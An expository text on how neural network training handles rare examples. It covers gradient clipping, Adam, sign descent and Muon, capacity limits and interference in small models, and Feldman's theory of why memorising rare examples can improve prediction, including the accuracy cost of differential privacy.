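Many training programs use *gradient clipping* to guard against huge steps. Usually, if the average gradient of a batch is longer than a set limit, the program shrinks it to that limit without changing its direction. Another form clips each example's gradient before averaging. The table shows the same ten examples, first with the original odd one and then with an odd one whose gradient is 100 times larger. The last row uses Chatterjee's method with one value clipped at each end.

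| Method | Step if the odd one contributes (0, 1) | Step if it contributes (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 10) |
| Whole batch, limit 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.09, 0.996) |
| Each example, limit 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Extremes for each parameter | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Clipping the whole batch prevents an enormous step, but the outlier still determines the step's direction, and the nine ordinary examples now have a tenth of their previous influence. Huang and colleagues recorded spikes of up to 1,000 times the typical gradient, which would have this effect wherever a single example caused them. Clipping each example's gradient restores the balance, but it requires computing each gradient separately, which takes more time or memory. This method is best known for its use in training with privacy guarantees, because it limits how much any one person's record can change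 the model. Only Chatterjee's method removes an unusual example whose gradient is of ordinary size.

Clipping can also change where training ends up. In the example of the 100 households, one of which claims 100 for a flood, a model can be trained to predict the same claim for every household by minimising half the squared error. Clipping each household's gradient at 1 turns the squared error into the Huber loss, so the prediction falls from 1 to about 0.01. Clipping the average gradient over all 100 households doesn't move the minimum, because that gradient is already zero there.

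With batches of ten households, however, whole-batch clipping does shift the result. In each pass through the data, nine batches contain no flood, and each pulls the prediction down with a force of m. One batch contains the flood and would pull the prediction up with a force of 10 − m, but clipping cuts this to 1. The forces balance when 9m = 1, so the prediction settles near 0.11. The loss alone would give a prediction of 1, so clipping removes most of the flood's influence. The size of this effect depends on the clipping limit, and a limit of 9 or more would have left the prediction at 1.

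### The dispute over heavy-tailed gradient noise

*Gradient noise* is the difference between the gradient of a random batch and that of the whole dataset. If the noise has a finite variance, averaging over 100 examples instead of one makes it ten times smaller. Heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance shrinks more slowly. With a tail index of 1.5, for example, the same averaging makes it only about 4.6 times smaller. Simsekli and colleagues argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the noise in real networks is heavy-tailed. Noise from a finite dataset always has a finite variance, so the argument is about which distribution better describes the observed sizes.

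Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. It trains language models much better than plain stochastic gradient descent, but researchers have disputed why. Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2020), attributed the gap to heavy-tailed gradient noise, which Adam's scaling would dampen. Kunstner and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2023 paper by increasing the batch size until no sampling noise was left. The gap remained, so noise can't be its main cause.

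Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that both sides were partly right. In their account, opposing groups of examples, rather than chance, give a few parameters very large gradients. This happens even when a step uses all the data, so larger batches don't help. To test the idea, they modified stochastic gradient descent to take steps of a fixed size wherever a parameter's gradient exceeded a threshold. This matched Adam on two image networks and in the early part of GPT-2's training. On the image networks, only about 10–25% of the parameters were above the threshold at any step. In one comparison, they stopped updating parameters below the threshold and saw no real difference. The results are good evidence that the large gradients are what matters, but they do not show that opposing groups cause them. The slow learning of rare words is another possible reason for Adam's advantage.

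If the optimizer uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, the step of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), and the model learns the odd example as fast as the other nine. The experiments by Chatterjee and by Chatterjee and Zielinski all used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the delay they measured may be shorter in a language model trained with Adam.

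## Rare classes and tasks: the effect of optimiser and model size

Sign-based steps remove the odd example's delay without changing the loss function, so the delay comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. In a language with tens of thousands of rare words, such a delay can last longer than the whole training run.

### One learning rate for every class

Kunstner and colleagues extend the example to any number of classes. Class k makes up a share π_k of the data and has its own parameter w_k, which starts at 1 and should end at 0. Its loss is ½w_k², so the average loss is Σ π_k · ½w_k² and the gradient for w_k is π_k w_k. With a learning rate of α, each step of gradient descent multiplies w_k by 1 − απ_k, so after t steps the error left on class k is (1 − απ_k)^t.

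Suppose the most common class has a frequency of 0.1, a rare class has a frequency of 0.0001, and the learning rate α is 10. The factor for the common class is 1 − 1 = 0, so a single step fits it exactly. The factor for the rare class is 0.999, so its error takes about 690 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate doesn't help much, because training on the common class diverges above 20, and just below 20 the rare class's error still takes about 350 steps to halve.

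Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount at each step, so π_k drops out because it affects the size of a gradient but not its sign. With steps of 0.01, both classes reach zero after 100 steps. In Adam, π_k largely cancels because it scales both the gradient and the running measure of gradient size that divides it. A disadvantage of fixed steps is that the parameters keep jumping back and forth across the minimum until the learning rate shrinks, though the minimum is the same and fits every class perfectly.

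If 100,000 classes follow Zipf's law and α is just large enough to fit the most common one in a single step, then απ_k is 1/k. After 1,000 steps, the thousandth class still has 37% of its error and the ten-thousandth has 90%. Classes beyond the ten-thousandth make up about 19% of the data, and each still has more than 90% of its error. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies how this problem grows with vocabulary size in a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Frequencies proportional to 1/k are the worst case for gradient descent, because a slower fall would make the classes less unequal and a faster one would leave too little data in the tail to matter much.

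Kunstner and colleagues also prove a result for cross-entropy, in a setting where all examples of a class are identical and training takes infinitely small steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k eventually falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t), so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls in proportion to e^(−ct), where c is the number of classes, regardless of how frequent the class is. They concede that this setting favours sign descent, because each class affects a separate set of parameters. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) proves an advantage for sign descent with finite steps, in a model where the classes affect one another.

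### Tests on text and images

To test whether real networks behave this way, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the text. Adam lowered the loss on every group, while stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The same pattern occurred on held-out text.

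A test on images separated the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has ten classes with about 5,000 images each. The researchers added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner, so that the new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent learned the original half but made almost no progress on the new half, while Adam learned both. When the network trained on the barcoded images alone, gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps. The barcoded images were therefore easy to learn, and gradient descent failed on them in the combined data because of the ten much larger classes. Every step used all the data, so gradient noise can't explain the failure.

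They also took two subsets of ImageNet, each with about 10,000 photographs. One had ten photographs per class, and the other had about 1,300/k photographs in the k-th class. ResNet-18 learned the even subset about equally well with either optimiser, but gradient descent fell behind on the rare classes of the uneven one.

Even a linear model showed the effect when trained on random inputs with unrelated labels. But the slowdown disappeared when the inputs were nearly at right angles to one another, because each example then has its own direction and the model learns it at a speed that does not depend on the size of its class. So imbalance slows gradient descent only when examples overlap, as they do in the upper layers of a language model. Gradient descent did eventually fit every class of the linear model, but the loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value only after 1,000 steps.

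If low frequency is what slows the learning of rare classes, giving them more weight in the loss should help. In the toy problem, a weight of 1/π_k cancels the effect of frequency completely, and a weight of 1/√π_k reduces a thousandfold difference in speed to about 32-fold. The 1/√π_k weighting improved gradient descent on all four problems tested (two with images, one with text and one with the linear model). The 1/π_k weighting sometimes did better on the linear model and the barcoded digits but could do worse on text and ImageNet. Weighting also changes the minimum of the loss, so where the next word is uncertain, a model trained to that minimum gives rare words more probability than their frequency warrants. An optimiser that equalises the steps avoids this problem because it leaves the loss unchanged.

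### How much of Adam's advantage this explains

Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam does better, and later experiments support their caution. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-style model on the human genome, split into single letters. The vocabulary had only five tokens, with nearly equal frequencies, yet Adam still reached a lower loss than gradient descent. Gradient descent could beat Adam on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, even though its 19,167 classes follow Zipf's law.

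With a fixed amount of training data, gradient descent did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, though the switch came at much larger batches for images than for text. Zhang and colleagues also tuned momentum (the share of earlier steps carried into the next one) for each batch size, which may have helped gradient descent.

These results count against rare classes as a general explanation of Adam's advantage. They are weaker evidence on whether gradient descent neglects rare classes, because the comparison uses the final loss averaged over all the data. The barcode experiment is still good evidence that gradient descent can neglect them, since the same images were easy to learn once the large classes were gone. However, imbalance alone seems unlikely to predict how serious the neglect will be in a well-tuned run.

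### Muon and directions in a weight matrix

Adam treats each parameter separately, but the parameters in a layer form a matrix, and a fact may be spread over many entries. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the whole matrix. Any gradient matrix G can be written as Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, a sum of patterns that each link an input direction vᵢ to an output direction uᵢ with strength sᵢ. The directions are at right angles to one another. Muon replaces every strength with 1 and takes the step Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ. (In practice it does this to a running sum of gradients, and only approximately.)

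Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that this suits the way language models store facts. In their account, a weight matrix acts as an associative memory which, for example, turns a vector for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" into a vector for "New York City". Each fact adds one pattern to the matrix, and the strength of that pattern in the gradient depends on how often the fact occurs.

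Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has to store a common fact with frequency 0.9 and a rare one with frequency 0.1. If the common fact needs a change only in the top-left entry and the rare one only in the bottom-right, sign descent moves both entries equally. Now suppose the common fact needs a change of ½ in all four entries, while the rare one needs ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. Weighted by frequency, these changes sum to 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Because all four sums are positive, sign descent adds the same amount to every entry. This is exactly the direction the common fact needs, but it does nothing to store the rare one. The table shows how far one step moves the matrix towards each fact.

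| Method | Separate entries: common, rare | Shared entries: common, rare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The theorem of Wang and colleagues generalises this to K facts whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Some facts share one frequency and the rest share another. Each method takes a single step from zero, large enough for the best-learned fact to have a probability of at least 1 − ε. Under Muon, the worst-learned fact has a probability of at least 1 − ε(1 + O(log K/K)), so it is almost as well learned. Under gradient descent, the worst-learned fact's probability shrinks towards zero as K grows. If a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, it shrinks at least as fast as K^(−15/16). Sign descent, which stands in for Adam, learns the facts as evenly as Muon for some choices of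 vectors, but for others the worst-learned fact's probability shrinks at least as fast as K^(−0.3).

A second theorem extends the result for Muon to many steps. The assumption about right angles is the weak point, because it can't hold exactly in a model that stores more facts than it has dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured the angles for 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found averages near 90°, which supports approximate independence.

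In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. How often each person appeared followed a power law. The researchers then asked the model for details such as a birthday or an employer and checked the first token of its answer. All the optimisers did well on people who appeared often. On rare people, gradient descent with momentum did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam.

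Muon helped most in the feed-forward layers and the two attention matrices that determine what information passes between tokens. Earlier research associates these parts of the network with stored facts. In one version of the model, trained on ordinary web text for 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only in those parts gave 3.59, about 94% of the improvement. Using it only in the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which gave 3.89. This fits the memory account, although a lower average loss doesn't show which tokens improved.

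The advantage also extends to new examples. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images in each of five classes and 250 in each of the other five. Muon classified test images from the small classes better than Adam and two related methods did, especially early in training, and remained competitive on the large classes. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that Muon learned faster than gradient descent on sets of digits where some classes had been reduced more than others. That comparison is weaker because every optimiser had the same learning rate, which produces steps of very different sizes in different methods.

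Balancing rare and common data is probably only part of Muon's benefit. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss along each optimiser's steps, since high curvature limits how large a useful step can be. On artificial text, the curvature gap between Adam and Muon grew from 0.63 times Muon's curvature on balanced data to 1.13 times that value as the data went from balanced to most imbalanced. More than half of the largest gap was therefore present with balanced data.

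### What a small model leaves out

So far, the model has been large enough to learn every class. If it is too small, the minimum of the loss can leave out a rare task, and a better optimiser would only reach that minimum sooner. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a network where all tasks share a limited number of hidden units (the network's width).

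Each of their artificial tasks has several features, which are directions in the input that the network needs to compute the answer. Feature j of task k has a strength λ_kj, the amount of error it removes when the task comes up. Task k comes up with frequency π_k, and the feature's *utility* is π_k λ_kj. All features are at right angles to each other, so leaving one out adds exactly its utility to the average loss. A network with N hidden units has room for N features, and its loss is lowest when it keeps the N with the highest utility.

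Suppose a common task has frequency 0.92 and a rare one 0.08, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Order | Feature | Frequency × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.920 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.230 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.102 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.080 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.058 |

A network with three hidden units uses all of them for the common task, although one would remove most of the error on the rare task. A network with four uses the fourth for the rare task. The rare task's second feature has a utility of only 0.02, and the network needs eight units before it learns that feature.

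Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 such tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. When they also varied how many features the tasks needed, utility still predicted the losses, but frequency alone did not. Extending some runs from 100,000 steps to a million made no difference to the tasks that did not fit, although even the smaller networks could learn each task when trained on it alone. These runs used a version of Adam, so equalising update sizes does not enable a network to learn a rare task when it lacks the capacity.

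### How a rare task gets overwritten

A small network makes some progress on a rare task each time it trains on an example of it, but later updates from common tasks change the same parameters and can undo that progress. This is called *gradient interference*. In the simplest case, two tasks share a single hidden unit that is already close to the common task's solution. An example of the rare task turns the unit slightly towards the rare task's solution, and each common example then turns it part of the way back. After G common steps with a learning rate of η, about (1 − 2η)^G of the progress on the rare task is left. If η is 0.01, 82% remains after 10 steps and only 13% after 100.

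A wider network loses less because it can fit the common tasks almost completely, after which their gradients are small. Huang and colleagues prove that the length of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(λδ), where δ is the part of those tasks, weighted by frequency, that the network has not yet captured, and λ is the highest utility among their features. Reducing δ a hundredfold therefore lowers this limit tenfold. Utility then determines whether a rare feature can keep its place. In the table, the rare task's first feature can't displace the common task's third, but it can keep its place when competing with the fourth.

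To test retention separately from frequency, the researchers withheld a rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. The task made up about 0.06% of the data in every run, so the batches ranged from roughly 20 examples every 64 steps to 390 every 1,280 steps. With longer gaps, networks of every width retained less of the rare task, and narrow networks retained much less, so the total number of examples was not all that mattered. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough for later batches to build on.

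### Invented tasks in language-model training

Huang and colleagues then inserted new tasks into the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens over about 50,000 steps. For each task, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned them the numbers 0 to 99, which were hidden from the model. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by another token that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. One training example was "address analyze pony", where "pony" means "true". In a second task, the answer is the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

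The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs. To answer correctly on the other half, a model has to learn the hidden order of the tokens or the rule for adding them. The tasks ranged in frequency from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and did better on unseen pairs. On the addition task, only larger models at the higher frequencies progressed from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones. On the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction inside a trained model that encoded the hidden order. When they replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, the answer changed to match the new order in 96% of cases, so the model was using the order rather than only recalling stored pairs.

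The effect of model size depended on how rare the task was. With about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had roughly the same loss on the task. Larger models reached that loss with less data, but the course of learning was the same. With only one example per batch of about four million tokens, the smaller models levelled off one by one at a higher task loss than the larger ones. Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more frequent may therefore be cheaper than using a larger model.

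They repeated the gap experiment with language models. Supplying examples every 100 batches gave a worse result than supplying the same number steadily, while short gaps made almost no difference. They also compared each batch's gradient with the direction that would most improve the comparison task, using only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When a batch contained 100 task examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter one.

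The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 to the task direction in the model with 20 million parameters, and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the model with 1 billion. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task's neurons much more in the small model. But on average it moved those neurons towards the task, which doesn't fit the overwriting account well. Huang and colleagues attribute the positive average to random collisions. The large swings from batch to batch are consistent with that, but the measurement doesn't directly show ordinary text erasing the task. The gap experiment is better evidence that models lose a task between examples.

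All the OLMo models also used the same initial learning rate. Small models often do best with a higher one, so some of the smallest may have learned less than they could have. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models, or models trained on far more data than usual for their size. They consider their account complementary to others, such as the explanation that large networks can represent a greater range of functions.

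The theory assumes a linear network with a separate output layer for each task, and the network is given task labels that real text doesn't have. It also assumes that tasks have no features in common, which is probably more important. A model that has learned English grammar from millions of common sentences doesn't need to learn it again for a sentence about okapis. When a rare task can reuse features like this, ordering by utility will underestimate how well a small model can do. The invented tasks used arbitrary tokens in an arbitrary order, so the models had little to reuse.

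## When memorising a rare example improves prediction

A network that has learned nothing it can reuse for a rare training example can still get it right by memorising the answer. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on heavy-tailed data, a learner has to memorise to predict new cases as accurately as the data allows. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually present memorisation as the opposite of generalisation.

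### A score for memorisation

Feldman measures how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on that example. For a training method A, a dataset S and the i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

where h is the trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose 95 of 100 networks label an okapi photograph correctly after training on it, but only 10 of 100 do so without it. Its score is 0.85. For an ordinary cat photograph the numbers might be 99 and 98, a score of 0.01, although the networks fit both photographs.

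The average score over all examples is almost exactly the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. A network overfits if it would predict better by fitting the training data less closely. The gap alone doesn't show this, though people often take it as a sign of overfitting. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) treats memorisation and overfitting as distinct.

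In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in ImageNet random labels, and a standard network still learned 91% of the labels, as Feldman reports. It was right on only 0.1% of new photographs, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Other photographs don't help predict a random label, so nearly all of the fit was memorisation. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still learned the real pattern, although test error rose with the share of random labels, according to *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023). So an inability to store arbitrary labels can't be what makes networks generalise.

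### Why a learner cannot skip singletons

Feldman assumes that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations with heavy-tailed frequencies. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of these combinations are far more common than others. Annotated image collections show this pattern. The subpopulations need not match named categories.

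He also assumes that a learner can't reliably label a subpopulation before seeing an example of it. In heavy-tailed data, many subpopulations occur exactly once. These *singletons* differ greatly in value, as shown in this table, adapted from one of his examples. Half of the 1,000 training photographs come from uncommon kinds, and half from kinds so rare that each kind hardly matters.

| Kinds | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | New photographs of the same kinds |
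|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Negligible | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

A learner that fits all 684 singletons will label that 18.4% of new photographs correctly. Fitting the 500 from negligible kinds brings almost no benefit but does no harm, because hardly any new photograph resembles them. A learner that fits no singletons has to guess on the 18.4%, and with two possible labels it loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Fitting only the 184 useful singletons would be enough, but the learner can't identify them, because all 684 occurred exactly once and nothing else in the data shows how common each one's kind is.

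### What each missed singleton costs

Feldman's theorem turns this into an inequality:

error(A) ≥ optimum + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

The optimum is the lowest average error that any method could reach with the same amount of data. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has occurred exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, then

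τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

τ₁ is an average of α, with each kind weighted by its chance of occurring once. In the table it comes to about 0.27/n. In the proof, a wrong answer on a kind adds exactly that kind's frequency to the error. The learner doesn't know the frequency, but its expected value after one occurrence is τ₁, so each missed singleton adds τ₁ to the expected error.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error. The rarest kind has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so fitting an average singleton reduces the error about five times as much as fitting one of the rarest kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its excess error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7%,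 above an optimal error of about 15%. With two classes, the excess is 4% and the optimal error is 8.5%.

Most of this added error comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If every rare kind were far rarer than that, a learner could ignore all the singletons with almost no increase in error, even in a dataset full of them.

### Wrong labels and guessable labels

Feldman shows that when some labels are wrong, the extra error from not fitting a singleton is multiplied by the label's margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the likeliest alternative. If annotators replaced 10% of labels at random, at least 90% of the extra error would remain. The learner should therefore fit every singleton, including the mislabelled ones. By contrast, memorising the label of a mislabelled cat among 1,000 correctly labelled ones can do harm, because the learner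 can infer the right label from the other cats.

The argument is weaker if rare examples are mislabelled more often than common ones, for instance because annotators mistake unfamiliar animals for familiar ones. The estimate that at least 3.3% of labels in widely used test sets are wrong doesn't show whether they are, since it averages over common and rare examples.

A learner also doesn't need to memorise a label it can infer. A network that has seen many other hoofed animals may recognise an okapi at first sight, in which case that okapi's memorisation score will be near zero. Sometimes a simple rule exists but the learner can't find it with the available computing power, so it still has to memorise. The amount of memorisation needed therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, and a network with more relevant knowledge should need less.

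Finally, a memorised label helps only if it affects predictions on similar inputs. Adding a lookup table that returned the right label for each exact training image would make a network's training accuracy perfect without changing its accuracy on new images. Feldman therefore assumes that a learner treats new members of a subpopulation much as it treats the training example from it. He proves this for certain linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than examples, but for deep networks he only argues that it is likely.

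### Removing memorised images

Researchers can test this assumption on real networks by removing memorised images and retraining. Computing the scores by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not.

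On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Images with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore somewhat more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

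Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training images that helped with individual test images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those were each paired with only one training image. They then retrained without the training images in the pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, memorising these images helped mainly with similar test images.

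Part of this benefit comes from overlap between the training and test sets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those were separate photographs that looked alike. ImageNet had 1,641 pairs, involving 2.9% of its test images, while MNIST, whose digits vary little, had only 35. The experiments show that memorising helped these networks, but the claim that every accurate method has to memorise still rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

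### Benign overfitting

In *benign overfitting*, a model fits its training data exactly, including the noise, and still predicts well. Suppose a taxi company records 1,000 rides of 2 km each, where 999 cost 4 and a clerk mistypes the last fare as 14. The model has a price per kilometre and a separate parameter for each ride that affects only that ride. Gradient descent starting at zero finds the exact fit with the smallest parameters. This fit sets the price at about 2.005 per kilometre and puts nearly all of the extra 10 into the mistyped ride's own parameter, so the model predicts 4.01 for a new 2 km ride.

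If the clerk mistypes 300 fares in the same way, the price rises to about 3.5 and the prediction to 7, so the overfitting is no longer benign. Overfitting can also do harm when the model links the noise to a feature that new cases share. Suppose the single mistyped ride was the only one after midnight, and the model also has a parameter for a night surcharge. The exact fit then splits the extra 10 equally between the two parameters, and every later prediction for a night ride is about 5 too high. But if 14 was the correct night fare, the same surcharge of 5 makes the prediction more accurate.

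According to the blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, ordinary overfitting distorts the whole function, as with the cubic fare curve, while benign overfitting distorts it only near the memorised examples. Feldman points out that in problems where researchers have proved exact fitting harmless, methods that don't fit the noise predict at least as well. Those proofs therefore don't explain why the most accurate image classifiers memorise, but his theory offers a reason.

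### When memorising replaces a better rule

Memorising can also do harm by removing the pressure to find a better rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In training, 90% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the network learns it first and gets 90% of the pictures right. If the pictures have no individual details, the network has to rely on the animal to get the other 10% right. But if each picture has random details of its own, the network can use them to memorise the exceptions, and the loss falls to zero. Training then no longer pushes the network to learn what the animals look like.

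In Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments, images of birds against the sky led a network to learn better features because the loss on those images stayed high. If the network memorised such images one by one, their loss would fall and they would no longer lead it to learn better features.

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many examples, if the background is easy enough to learn and the random details have enough dimensions. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without the details. Without them, the model labels almost every new animal correctly. With them, it follows the background, so it is right only half the time when new animals appear equally often on each background. It gets 10% of new animals wrong even when the mix of backgrounds is the same as in training, so the harm extends to in-distribution pictures. The result is compatible with Feldman's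 theorem because a learner could have inferred the labels of the exceptions from the other pictures.

Ordinary training produced a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy was only 72.6% on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Bayat and colleagues then used predictions from networks that had not trained on a given picture to find labels that could only be memorised, and gave those pictures more influence on training. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1% and reduced the average to 90.4%. Two other methods reached about 90% on the worst group, so the comparison does not isolate memorisation as the cause. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives more direct evidence, finding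 that a small set of neurons strongly affected training accuracy on such minority examples but had little effect on the majority, and that test accuracy on the minority was poor.

### What limiting memorisation costs rare groups

Medical records and private messages are a reason to forbid memorisation even where it would improve prediction. *Differential privacy* guarantees that changing one person's record hardly changes what the training method is likely to produce. In the version that protects only labels, changing one label can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ten classes, ε = ln 6 and δ = 0, a network can fit a singleton with an unguessable label at most 60% of the time, which is six times the 10% expected by chance.

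Feldman calculates the cost of this limit for groups whose kinds follow Zipf's law.

| Kinds in the group | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

The same privacy guarantee therefore lowers accuracy by at least twice as many points for the smaller group, or the more varied one. The first group loses the most, though, relative to the lowest possible error.

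Feldman also cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on differential privacy and by Hooker and colleagues on compression, which shrinks a trained network to save memory or computing time. Both techniques reduced accuracy more for less common groups, and most of all on atypical examples. He also quotes results from 2017 in which a model trained with differential privacy read 82.7% of house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for a model trained without it. Better methods may narrow that gap, but he argues that part of it is inherent in heavy-tailed data.

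Feldman suggests a weaker limit for small groups, which would protect their members' privacy less. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) call for training methods that treat valid atypical examples differently from noise, since methods that suppress both lose examples that matter for fairness. When an example is the only one of its kind, telling whether it is valid or noise would require information beyond the example itself, such as a second annotator's opinion.

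### Whether the theory carries over to language models

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of its tasks, every example is a string of d bits. Each string belongs to a kind, which has fixed values at certain positions and random values elsewhere. A learner can't determine from one example which positions are fixed. A second example would rule out about half of the random positions, but some kinds appear only once in the training data. To recognise the next member of such a kind as well as possible, the learner has to store most of the string, including the random part. Similarly, a language model trained on only one notice about a rare medicine can't determine whether the phone number in it is a helpline that will recur or the author's own.

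Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with near-optimal accuracy on such tasks must store an amount of information proportional to n × d, much of it irrelevant. In a task that imitates next-word prediction, the learner must store a large subset of the examples almost completely. For some of the tasks, a far smaller model would be enough if there were more examples of each kind. The proofs assume that the kinds are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification for natural language and expect weaker results without it. Some verbatim memorisation is therefore likely in language models, but the theory doesn't show how much is useful.

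According to Usynin and colleagues, experiments on large text datasets have found, as in image datasets, many training examples that strongly affect a few particular test examples. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalise from facts learned by rote once further training gives the memorised wording a meaning. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations. Other memorised text seems dispensable, since *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a training method that keeps memorised text separate from general abilities, so that researchers can later remove the text without lowering performance.

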